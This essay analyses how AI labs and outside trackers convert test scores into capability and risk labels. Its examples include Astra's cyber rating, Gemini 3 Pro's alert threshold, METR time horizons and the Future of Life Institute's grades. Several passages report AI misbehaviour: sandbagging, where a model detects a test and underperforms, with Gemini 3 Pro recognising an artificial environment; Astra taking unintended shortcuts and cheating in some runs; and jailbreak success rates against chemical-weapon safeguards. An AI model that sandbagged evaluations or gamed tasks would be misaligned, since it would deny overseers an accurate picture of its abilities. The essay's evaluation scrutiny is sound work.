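Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side of the line, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It decided that Sonnet 4 had not. The noise in the trial makes this distinction reasonable. Anthropic reported spreads of 11 to 13 percentage points around the average scores. If those are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% range for the uplift is 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4, which includes 2.8, and 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4, which does not.

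The trial was much less suited to showing that a model had crossed the threshold. The control group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would have required a score of 125%. Anthropic's alternative cut-off was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it would have required 105%, which is also impossible.

The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the model as an attacker might, noted substantially more risk in some steps in acquiring a weapon. The model still did poorly in other key steps, and every participant in the trial made critical errors. Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 fell short of the next threshold, ASL-4, which gave readers an upper limit.

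Anthropic also had a practical reason to release Opus 4 under ASL-3. It wrote that doing so let it develop and refine the safeguards before it needed them, and that it might remove them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. This was a sensible reason to act early, but it has no bearing on whether Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan was not entirely certain that the model posed severe bioweapon risks. He said the company could not rule out the model helping a novice terrorist, "someone like Timothy McVeigh", the Oklahoma City bomber.

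Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asks whether Anthropic's evaluations "support this decision". The answer depends on which claim they have to support. A trial with about nine people per group, all of whom made critical errors, would support "reached" poorly but "cannot rule out" much better, because the latter requires only that the danger remain a realistic possibility.

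Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and do multi-step research. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) said the company would treat the system as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The summary gave no probability, and a lack of definitive evidence is compatible with either a 10% or an 80% chance that the system could provide such help.

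The precaution was still in place in September 2026, when OpenAI was "treating" a much stronger model, Astra, as High in this field. Astra had exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, but OpenAI thought two of those three might have become too easy to be informative. Astra passed one of those two only because OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating the model. OpenAI added that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

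Yet in its summary of the same ratings, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists a determination that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry. Someone who read only the summary would think OpenAI had established that Astra has this ability, when the details show that OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

In a rare case in cybersecurity, a developer replaced the precautionary label with a firm one within weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, citing a few days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. It said the model's performance was strong but did not name any tests or publish any scores. Readers could tell from the label only that OpenAI thought the chance of Astra being Critical was high enough to act on.

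OpenAI did act on it by tightening security and pausing some internal work. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold, citing further evidence and evaluations since August. It did not date each test, but two kinds of evidence were the main justification for the firmer wording.

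One was the set of 20 newer flaws, which Astra could not have memorised because they became public after its knowledge cutoff. OpenAI had good reason to worry about contamination in the original benchmark, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that to break in. Astra did far better on the newer flaws than OpenAI's previous model, and in the process it found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

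The other was a set of expert-led attacks on real, widely used software. The experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but they could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the defences in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system into one with full control.

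These were rule-in tests in Anthropic's sense. A high benchmark score leaves doubt about whether the skill carries over to real targets, but a working attack on the current version of a browser leaves very little. Failure would have been less conclusive, because Astra might have succeeded with more time or better tools.

Some evidence pointed the other way. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. It did solve 86 of the 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. The difference from OpenAI's results may come from the targets or the test conditions. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. Even after the new evidence, the rating depended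 partly on how OpenAI interpreted "hardened" and "many".

### Gemini 4 Argon and the negative finding

Google has another way to warn about a model without declaring that it has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' policy documents, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the CCL. This is a stronger statement than "cannot rule out" because Google took the position that the model was still below the CCL.

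In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. It also found that some parts of the research were becoming automated, but that humans remained involved. One of Google DeepMind's CCLs requires AI to have substantially sped up AI development, so the first finding is evidence that Argon has not reached it.

The phrase "no significant acceleration" can mean that Google would have noticed an acceleration and did not see one, or that its measurements were too rough to tell. Suppose the pace of research varies so much from month to month that nobody could detect a speed-up of less than 30%. A real speed-up of 20% would then produce the same finding as no speed-up. That finding is enough for "not reached" under the ordinary burden of proof, but under the reversed burden Google would also have to show that its methods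 could have detected an acceleration large enough to matter.

Low test scores have a similar problem, because they are evidence of safety only if the model performed as well as it could. In its chapter on weapons, Google therefore considers whether Argon could recognise tests and deliberately underperform.

### Are precautionary labels more reliable?

A good argument for trusting precautionary labels more than others is that a cautious developer misses fewer dangerous models. Suppose that 10 of 100 models have reached a threshold. A cautious developer labels 40 models, including all 10, while a strict developer labels only 10 and gets 7 of them right. The strict developer misses three dangerous models, and one of those could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

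But a "cannot rule out" label from the cautious developer is weaker evidence that a model has reached the threshold. Only 10 of its 40 labelled models (25%) have reached it, compared with 70% of the strict developer's. The cautious developer's "not reached" rating is more reliable, because none of its 60 unlabelled models has reached the threshold, compared with 3 of the strict developer's 90.

Precautionary labels may also make raters seem to agree more than they do. Suppose five raters put the chance that Heron has reached a threshold at 8%, 15%, 30%, 50% and 70%. All five would choose "cannot rule out" if the cut-off were 5%, but they would split three to two if it were 40%. The unanimous label would hide that one rater thinks the danger unlikely and another thinks it probable. The low cut-off also only moves the disagreement to weaker models. If the same raters put a weaker model at 2%,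 3%, 4%, 6% and 9%, they would split at the 5% cut-off and agree at the 40% one.

A precautionary label is also very hard to prove wrong. If OpenAI's experts had tried throughout August to break into systems and failed every time, the company could have withdrawn Astra's designation and still correctly said that it could not rule out Critical on 7 August. If a long record of such labels contained no errors, that would mostly be because "cannot rule out" is such a weak claim.

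The reader also cannot work back from the label to the probability. Someone who knows that Alder's cut-off is 5%, and that Alder switches to "reached" at 90%, can infer only that the probability is between the two. OpenAI and Anthropic published neither figure when they announced the designations for Astra, ChatGPT agent and Opus 4, so their readers could infer even less. If models keep improving and tests do not, a developer will eventually attach the label to every new model, and it will no longer help anyone tell them apart.

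Defenders of precautionary labels can reply that none of this matters much, because the labels are meant to trigger safeguards, not measure models. By that standard, the August designation did well. It brought in stricter controls 25 days before OpenAI was ready to say "meets", while people inside the company were already working with Astra. Waiting for proof would have left a model with Critical abilities under weaker controls during that time. If the evidence had gone the other way, the stricter controls would have delayed some work.

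This is a convincing defence of the decision to act, but it does not make the label a good source of information about the model, and readers use the published labels to compare models. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the trigger is in the right place. If Alder published its 10% estimate and its 5% cut-off, a critic could argue that the estimate was too low, or that a miss in biology is far worse than 19 false alarms. With only "cannot rule out", the critic cannot tell which of the two to dispute.

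Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. The company can use these assessments to explain how strong the evidence is, but readers learn the probability only if it chooses to include one.

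## How test scores are turned into labels

Most status ratings start from test scores, and cut-offs determine which label a score gets. Suppose the cut-off for "High" is 80% on a cybersecurity test. A model that scores 81% gets the same label as one that scores 99%, but a different label from one that scores 79%, even though running the test again could easily swap the labels of the 79% and 81% models. A reader who sees only the label doesn't know how far the score was from the cut-off or how precise the measurement was.

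Very different models can share a label. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research institute Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its general index of AI capabilities. The label "did not meet the standard" is correct for all six but doesn't show how they differ.

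### Gemini 3 Pro's cybersecurity rating

The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested the model on two sets of hacking challenges in November 2025. The older set covers single steps of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw, and the model solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges. The newer set simulates whole attacks, in which the model has to find a way in, map the network and then exploit a second flaw. The model solved none of these 13 challenges from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the cybersecurity Critical Capability Level (CCL) but not the CCL itself.

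Both scores come from very few challenges. If the 12 older challenges are a fair sample of their kind, solving 11 of them is compatible with a true solve rate as low as about 62% (the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval). Solving none of 13 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 21% (a one-sided 95% limit), because a model with that rate would have a 0.79¹³, or roughly 5%, chance of failing all 13. A model that solves one in ten would fail all 13 about a quarter of the time.

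Google DeepMind wrote that the newer results "confirm" that Gemini 3 Pro is below the CCL. That depends on the solve rate at which a model would reach the CCL, which the company didn't give. The 13 failures are plenty if that rate is 50% but too few if it is 10%, because it would take 29 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on the model's solve rate below 10%. Google DeepMind called the results preliminary, and its cybersecurity experts made the final decision after reviewing them.

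Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already met the alert threshold without reaching the CCL, when the Gemini 2.5 models could solve only 6 of the 12 hard challenges. The score then nearly doubled without changing the label.

The number of challenges a model is said to have solved also depends on how many attempts it gets. Google DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in at least one of 75 attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a challenge. It has an 18% chance of solving the challenge in 10 attempts and a 78% chance in 75 (1 − 0.98⁷⁵). Given 12 such challenges, it would solve about two on average with 10 attempts at each, and about nine with 75. Counting a single success is sensible if the imagined attacker can keep trying, but it exaggerates the danger if one failed attempt sets off an alarm.

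In two of the 11 solved challenges, the model found a shortcut the designers hadn't intended. The company's experts thought it could probably have solved both the intended way, so they counted both as solved. Without those two, the score would be 9 of 12, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 43%.

### Reading a level off a curve

Google DeepMind's two sets leave a gap in the middle. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly everything in one and nothing in the other, so the point at which it starts to fail lies somewhere between them, where there were no challenges. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a method that covers the whole range. (Irregular is the security company whose tests of Astra found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.)

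Testers sort their challenges by difficulty, run each one several times and plot the success rate at each difficulty level. The curve usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle zone and ends near zero. The testers choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the difficulty at which the curve crosses it is the model's capability level.

Here are made-up results for Heron and a second imaginary model, Egret.

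| Difficulty level | Heron's success rate | Egret's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 100% |
| 4 | 70% | 90% |
| 6 | 30% | 20% |
| 8 | 5% | 0% |

If straight lines connect these points, Heron crosses 10% at level 7.6 and Egret at level 7.0, so Heron gets the higher capability level. But if the testers had chosen 50%, Egret would have scored slightly higher, at 5.1 to Heron's 5.0. Heron is more useful to an attacker who can try a hard target repeatedly, and Egret to one who has a single chance at an easier target. Irregular accepts that a single number loses this kind of information, but argues that decision-makers often need one.

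Irregular uses threat models to turn capability levels into risk ratings. Each threat model may list several combinations of abilities that would be enough for an attack. For example, a model that can only write convincing phishing messages can't attack a large company's network by itself. The risk is very different if it also has basic skills in exploiting flaws and moving through a network.

The method is more orderly than a general impression, but people still have to grade the challenges, choose the success rate and write the list of combinations. In *Introducing SOLVE*, Irregular calls its system for grading difficulty "version 0.5" and asks other researchers for comments. A grading mistake could affect several developers at once, since both OpenAI and Anthropic use Irregular's tests, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*.

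METR applies the same idea to software tasks, but measures difficulty by how long human experts take. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, called its time horizon. The curve has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *α* reflects the model's ability and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*).

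GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance at every task of about that length.

Equal steps on this scale aren't equal gains in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and finds that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A cut-off at 15 minutes could give different labels to two models of almost equal ability.

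The choice of curve can also change a label. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. With the same test results, a model's 50% horizon could therefore drop from 10 hours to 6.5, putting it below an 8-hour cut-off.

### How examiners set a pass mark

Designers of professional exams have set cut-offs for much longer than AI developers have. One of their most common methods is named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Each expert on a panel imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass, and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. Each expert's estimates add up to a suggested pass mark, and the average of these marks becomes the cut-off. Many panels then discuss their differences, look at real candidates' results and estimate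 again.

Google DeepMind could have a panel of experts set the cut-off for its 12 hard challenges. Each expert would imagine a model that only just gives attackers the CCL's "sufficient uplift" and estimate its chance of solving each challenge. If three experts' estimates add up to 7.2, 8.4 and 9.0, the average is 8.2, so a model would have to solve 9 challenges to get the label. The spread would also show readers how much the experts disagreed about the cut-off. This is harder to do for AI models than in medicine, because medical examiners have met plenty of borderline students but nobody has much experience of borderline models.

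Examiners also measure classification consistency, the share of candidates who would get the same result on two equivalent versions of a test. This is what a cut-off of 9 out of 12 would give, if success on each challenge is independent of the others:

| Model's true solve rate | Chance of getting the label | Chance that two versions agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 86% |
| 75% | 65% | 54% |
| 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

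When a model is right at the cut-off, two versions of the test give it the same label only slightly more than half the time. This is acceptable in an exam if most candidates are well above or below the pass mark. The problem is worse for capability ratings because labels are least consistent when a model is close to a threshold, which is when developers and the public care most about them.

A longer test helps most with models that are near the cut-off but not on it. A model with a true solve rate of 65% would wrongly get the label about 35% of the time on the 12-challenge test. With 120 challenges and the same 75% pass mark, that error rate falls to about 1%.

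METR had some success with this approach in January 2026, when it expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the extra tasks need to be of the right difficulty. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the test because only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 differed.

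### Errors that a longer test leaves in place

More tasks reduce random error, but they don't reduce errors that push every result in the same direction, which can come from how testers set up a model. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. With a cut-off of 85%, the model's label would depend entirely on which set-up was used.

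The adapted set-up is better evidence of what a determined user could get out of the model, while the standard one is fairer for comparing models from different companies. Google DeepMind faced the same choice with Gemini 3 Pro, and gave it a web search tool and longer runs than earlier models. It acknowledged that this prevented a strict comparison, but gave priority to measuring the newest model accurately. Some of the rise from 6 challenges to 11 may therefore come from better tools. It can't come from extra attempts, at least compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 100 attempts while Gemini 3 Pro had 75.

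Contamination works in a similar way. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain type of problem, but its training data included the answers to a quarter of the test. It scores 70% (all of the 25% it was trained on, plus 60% of the other 75%). Adding more problems from the same source doesn't correct the score if the training data included the answers to a quarter of those as well. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, which makes contamination less likely.

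Faulty tasks can make a very high cut-off impossible to meet. METR (2026) considered measuring a 99% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time, and estimated that this would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. But if 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would be measured as zero.

The difficulty scale can also be wrong. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January test and relied on estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person usually differs from another, the models' time horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.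 Errors in the human times can therefore make a label based on an exact number of hours unreliable without invalidating a chart of progress.

Tests also become too easy. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a useful test needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. By spring 2026, METR was running short of hard tasks, and its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 stretched from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached the top of the range METR's tasks could measure. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so METR stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours.

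In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) warned that the capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Yet METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so it is unclear what a model has to do to be above the bar. Open-ended tasks may keep a test from becoming too easy, but they make the labels vague again.

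*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes ability profiles, which preserve much of the information lost in a single label. The method uses 18 scales, with no ceiling, to rate what each test question demands of a model. The researchers used these scales to build profiles of 15 models, and could then predict the models' success on individual questions, even in new tests.

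Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does this whenever it detects a test, adding more tasks won't correct the score. Google DeepMind found several transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro clearly identified its environment as artificial. In one, the model wrote that its instructions were "likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment". The company found no examples of sandbagging. It ran automated checks in every field but reports manual inspection only for AI research and misalignment, so the evidence against sandbagging is weaker for the cybersecurity score.

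### Should the cut-off be a fixed number?

A fixed number makes lapses easier to identify, as Anthropic's review of its first year showed. It would also let a developer use the examiners' statistics to publish the chance that a model would have received a different label on another version of the test. Nobody can calculate that chance for Gemini 3 Pro's CCL rating, because experts decided the rating without a published pass mark.

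But a model can reach a fixed score well before it is dangerous, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping prespecified tests. If Google DeepMind had set its CCL at 11 of the 12 older challenges, Gemini 3 Pro would have reached it despite failing every realistic attack in the newer set, so the company's experts were right to look at both sets. A fixed cut-off also works only if the test set-up stays the same, and a developer that kept its tools from two years ago for consistency would underestimate its newest models.

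People can still disagree about whether a numerical threshold has been met. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires AI progress to be twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company wrote in the filing for its stock market listing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its investigation of Anthropic, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

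METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The cut-off of 2 is well inside that interval. Outsiders can do little to narrow it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). Even METR, which saw that evidence, thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

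Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by stating how sure it must be before it treats the threshold as reached. On METR's figures, Anthropic hasn't reached the threshold if the whole interval must be above 2, but it has if the threshold counts as reached until the whole interval is below 2. If the best estimate decides, the answer depends on whether "roughly twice" means 1.9 or 2.1.

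## How public trackers and scorecards assign ratings

Organisations outside the AI companies also publish ratings, using four main methods. Some publish test scores and leave readers to choose a label. Some have experts place AI on a scale of levels. Others sort models into green, yellow and red zones, or ask a panel to grade the companies.

### Scores without labels

The security company Gray Swan keeps the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. In early December 2026, it had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. They keep the questions private so that the answers don't end up in training data.

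In the November results, a single attempt to get past the safeguards against chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has about a 51% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once (1 − 0.986⁵⁰) and about a 95% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. Readers might therefore call Astra's safeguards strong or weak depending on whether they worry more about a curious person who tries once or a terrorist who keeps trying.

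Gray Swan leaves that choice to readers, but journalists often make it before readers do. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, fared worst. The "wide" in that title is also a label with no published cut-off.

Many of Gray Swan's scores also don't measure the capabilities that developers rate. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of its runs on ordinary tasks, but that is little evidence of whether it could break into a well-defended computer system. OpenAI rated an earlier Astra model Critical for that kind of ability.

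Epoch AI, the research institute that tested models on its own staff's work, also runs the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which measures general capability. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models score close to 100%, so Epoch AI combines 41 of them into one number. It works out how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that have taken several, and fits a curve to each benchmark's results. In its usual form, the curve is

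expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ECI, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and *a* is 0.2. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 50%, and one with an ECI of 160 should score 88%. Going from 170 to 180 is an equal step on the index, but it raises the expected score only from 98.2% to 99.8%, so this benchmark can barely tell those two models apart.

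Epoch AI's index has no levels and no maximum. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it warns that the values are "meaningless by themselves". A score of 155 would put a model ahead of GPT-5 but wouldn't show whether it is dangerous. Epoch also recalculates all the scores together when new results arrive, so a model's score can change slightly even if nobody has retested it.

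Researchers at both trackers use judgment to choose the benchmarks and decide what counts as cheating, but neither tracker needs raters to agree on a label afterward.

### Levels chosen by experts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, rates AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas of human ability, such as language, creativity and problem solving. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can do everything a human can in that area. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales, using test results where good tests existed and their own judgment where none did. Another 25 researchers then reviewed the scales.

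The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts AI at level 2 or 3 in all nine areas as of November 2024. This is partly because the experts built the scales with the steps AI had already achieved at the bottom and the remaining ones at the top. A group that divided past progress into more steps, or remaining progress into fewer, could have put the same systems at level 4.

The rule for awarding a level is also unclear. The overview requires a system to have "most aspects" of the ability described at that level, while the chapter on methods says that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects". OECD's experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language. The models made up facts and did poorly at analytical reasoning but met most of the other requirements for level 3, so they got a 3 instead of the 2 they would have got under the stricter rule.

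The experts were less generous about problem solving. They found that language models met some of the requirements for level 3 but were too unreliable, and OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts them at level 1. Older systems that follow explicit logical rules got a 2, which became the rating for AI as a whole because OECD rates the best system of any kind in each area. The 3 in creativity was earned by systems such as AlphaZero, a 2017 program that taught itself chess and other board games. Language models are typically at level 2 in creativity, so someone who took the overall rating as a description of ChatGPT would overrate it.

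The overview gives one level and a short explanation for each area, but not the individual experts' ratings. The OECD planned the first update for early 2026, along with a monthly survey of experts, but the overview still describes AI as it was in November 2024. A 2026 working paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, estimates which jobs AI could affect most by comparing the overview's levels with the abilities that different jobs require, so a mistaken level could distort those estimates.

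*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) proposes a better-known scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. The scale comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, so it isn't strictly an outside rating. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. A Competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile and a Virtuoso one the 99th. Each level has a narrow version for single tasks and a general version for many.

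The researchers chose the example systems themselves. The version of their table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Gemini, and Meta's Llama 2 at the general "Emerging" level. Those examples are now about three years old, and the scale is a proposal rather than an ongoing tracker.

### Green, yellow and red zones

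*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) sorts models into coloured zones using two lines for each type of risk. A red line marks an intolerable level of risk, and a yellow line is an early warning. Green models need only routine monitoring, yellow models need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and red models require suspending development, release or both.

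The 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* rated all the recent frontier models it covered green or yellow. For self-replication and deception, most models were green, but some reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) were yellow. Version 1.5 (2026) covers five areas of risk, down from seven in the first edition, and no longer includes biological and chemical weapons.

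A model's zone can depend on how its developer releases it as well as on what it can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts red and yellow lines from a later version of the Shanghai framework, but recommends more cautious triggers for open-weight models because a developer can't monitor or recall a model that people have already downloaded. Suppose the yellow line is a score of 60% for models that stay on the company's servers and 45% for open-weight models. If Heron scores 50%, it is green while its developer controls access and turns yellow if the developer publishes its weights.

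Two models with different colour ratings may therefore be equally capable. When setting thresholds, Tse and colleagues also consider how well society could cope with an attack.

Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, an independent organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. Z.AI therefore helped write rules that could apply to its own models, much as Google DeepMind researchers placed their company's Gemini on the AGI scale.

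### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices rather than their models' capabilities. It is still useful here because the institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, explains how its panel turns evidence into ratings.

For the Summer 2026 edition, seven expert reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and gave it to the reviewers, who each graded only the areas that matched their expertise. They graded against fixed standards rather than ranking the companies. The institute then converted the grades to numbers, averaged them in each area, and averaged the six area scores to get each company's overall score.

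The reviewers could decide how much weight to give each indicator. Suppose a company tests its models well but never lets outsiders check the results. One reviewer might give it a B because of the testing and another a D because of the secrecy, even if they agree on every fact. The institute acknowledges the tension between this freedom and consistency across the panel.

Averaging can also make a small disagreement look important. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C. If five reviewers graded each area, raising one reviewer's grade in one area from C (2.0) to C+ (2.3) would add 0.06 to OpenAI's score for that area and 0.01 to its overall score. Two such changes would have kept OpenAI's grade at C+.

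The steps between grades aren't all the same size. D− is worth 0.7 and F is worth zero, so lowering a grade from D− to F takes off more than twice as much as lowering it from C+ to C.

Averaging can completely hide a larger disagreement. A company averages 2.0 if all six reviewers give it a C, but also if three give it a B and three give it a D. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed. It does name its reviewers and publish the evidence they saw, so anyone could grade the same companies from the same material.

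| Source | Scale | Who assigns the rating | How it combines results or opinions | Individual ratings public? | Latest edition and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Percentages | No label; staff run the tests | Averages runs or scenarios | Test results are | Updated with new models; last change 2 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Number with no maximum | No label; a statistical model gives the score | Fits all benchmark results together | No individual raters | Recalculated as results arrive |
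| OECD | Levels 1 to 5 | Expert group | One level per area | Not in the overview | November 2024; update planned for early 2026 |
| Morris and colleagues | "No AI" to "Superhuman" | The researchers | No panel | No individual raters | 2023 proposal |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Green, yellow, red | The lab | Compares results with the lines | No panel ratings | July 2025; version 1.5 in February 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute | A+ to F | Seven outside experts | Averages grades | No | July 2026; twice a year |

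### What "emerging" can mean

None of these six scales uses "threshold reached". The closest equivalent is crossing one of Shanghai AI Lab's lines. Only the AGI scale has "Emerging" as a formal level, but people often use the word about AI, and it can mean at least four things: that an ability is weak, has only just appeared, is growing, or is still supported by little evidence.

These meanings can lead to opposite ratings. Suppose several good studies show that Heron completes 30% of a set of laboratory-planning tasks, about the same as its predecessors over the past two years. Egret completes 4% in one small test, up from zero six months ago.

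| Meaning of "emerging" | Does it fit Heron? | Does it fit Egret? |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is weak but useful | Yes | No, 4% is too little |
| The ability has just appeared | No | Yes |
| The ability is growing | No | Yes |
| The evidence is still thin | No | Yes |

A careful rater using the first meaning would call Heron's ability "emerging" and Egret's "absent", while a careful rater using the second would call Heron's "established" and Egret's "emerging". They agree about every test result but disagree about both labels, and further testing wouldn't resolve the disagreement unless the results changed.

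The four meanings of "emerging" also stop applying for different reasons. A weak ability stays "emerging" until the model gets better, however long that takes. An ability that has just appeared stops being new with time. A growing ability stops being "emerging" if progress stalls, and thin evidence becomes solid when someone does another study. If a tracker removes the label from Heron, readers can't tell which of these has happened.

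Morris and colleagues avoid much of this confusion by publishing a definition. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises their "Emerging" level as "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human", so the label depends only on how strong an ability is, and the ability doesn't have to be new. One of the narrow systems at this level is SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that moved toy blocks in a simulated world in response to typed instructions.

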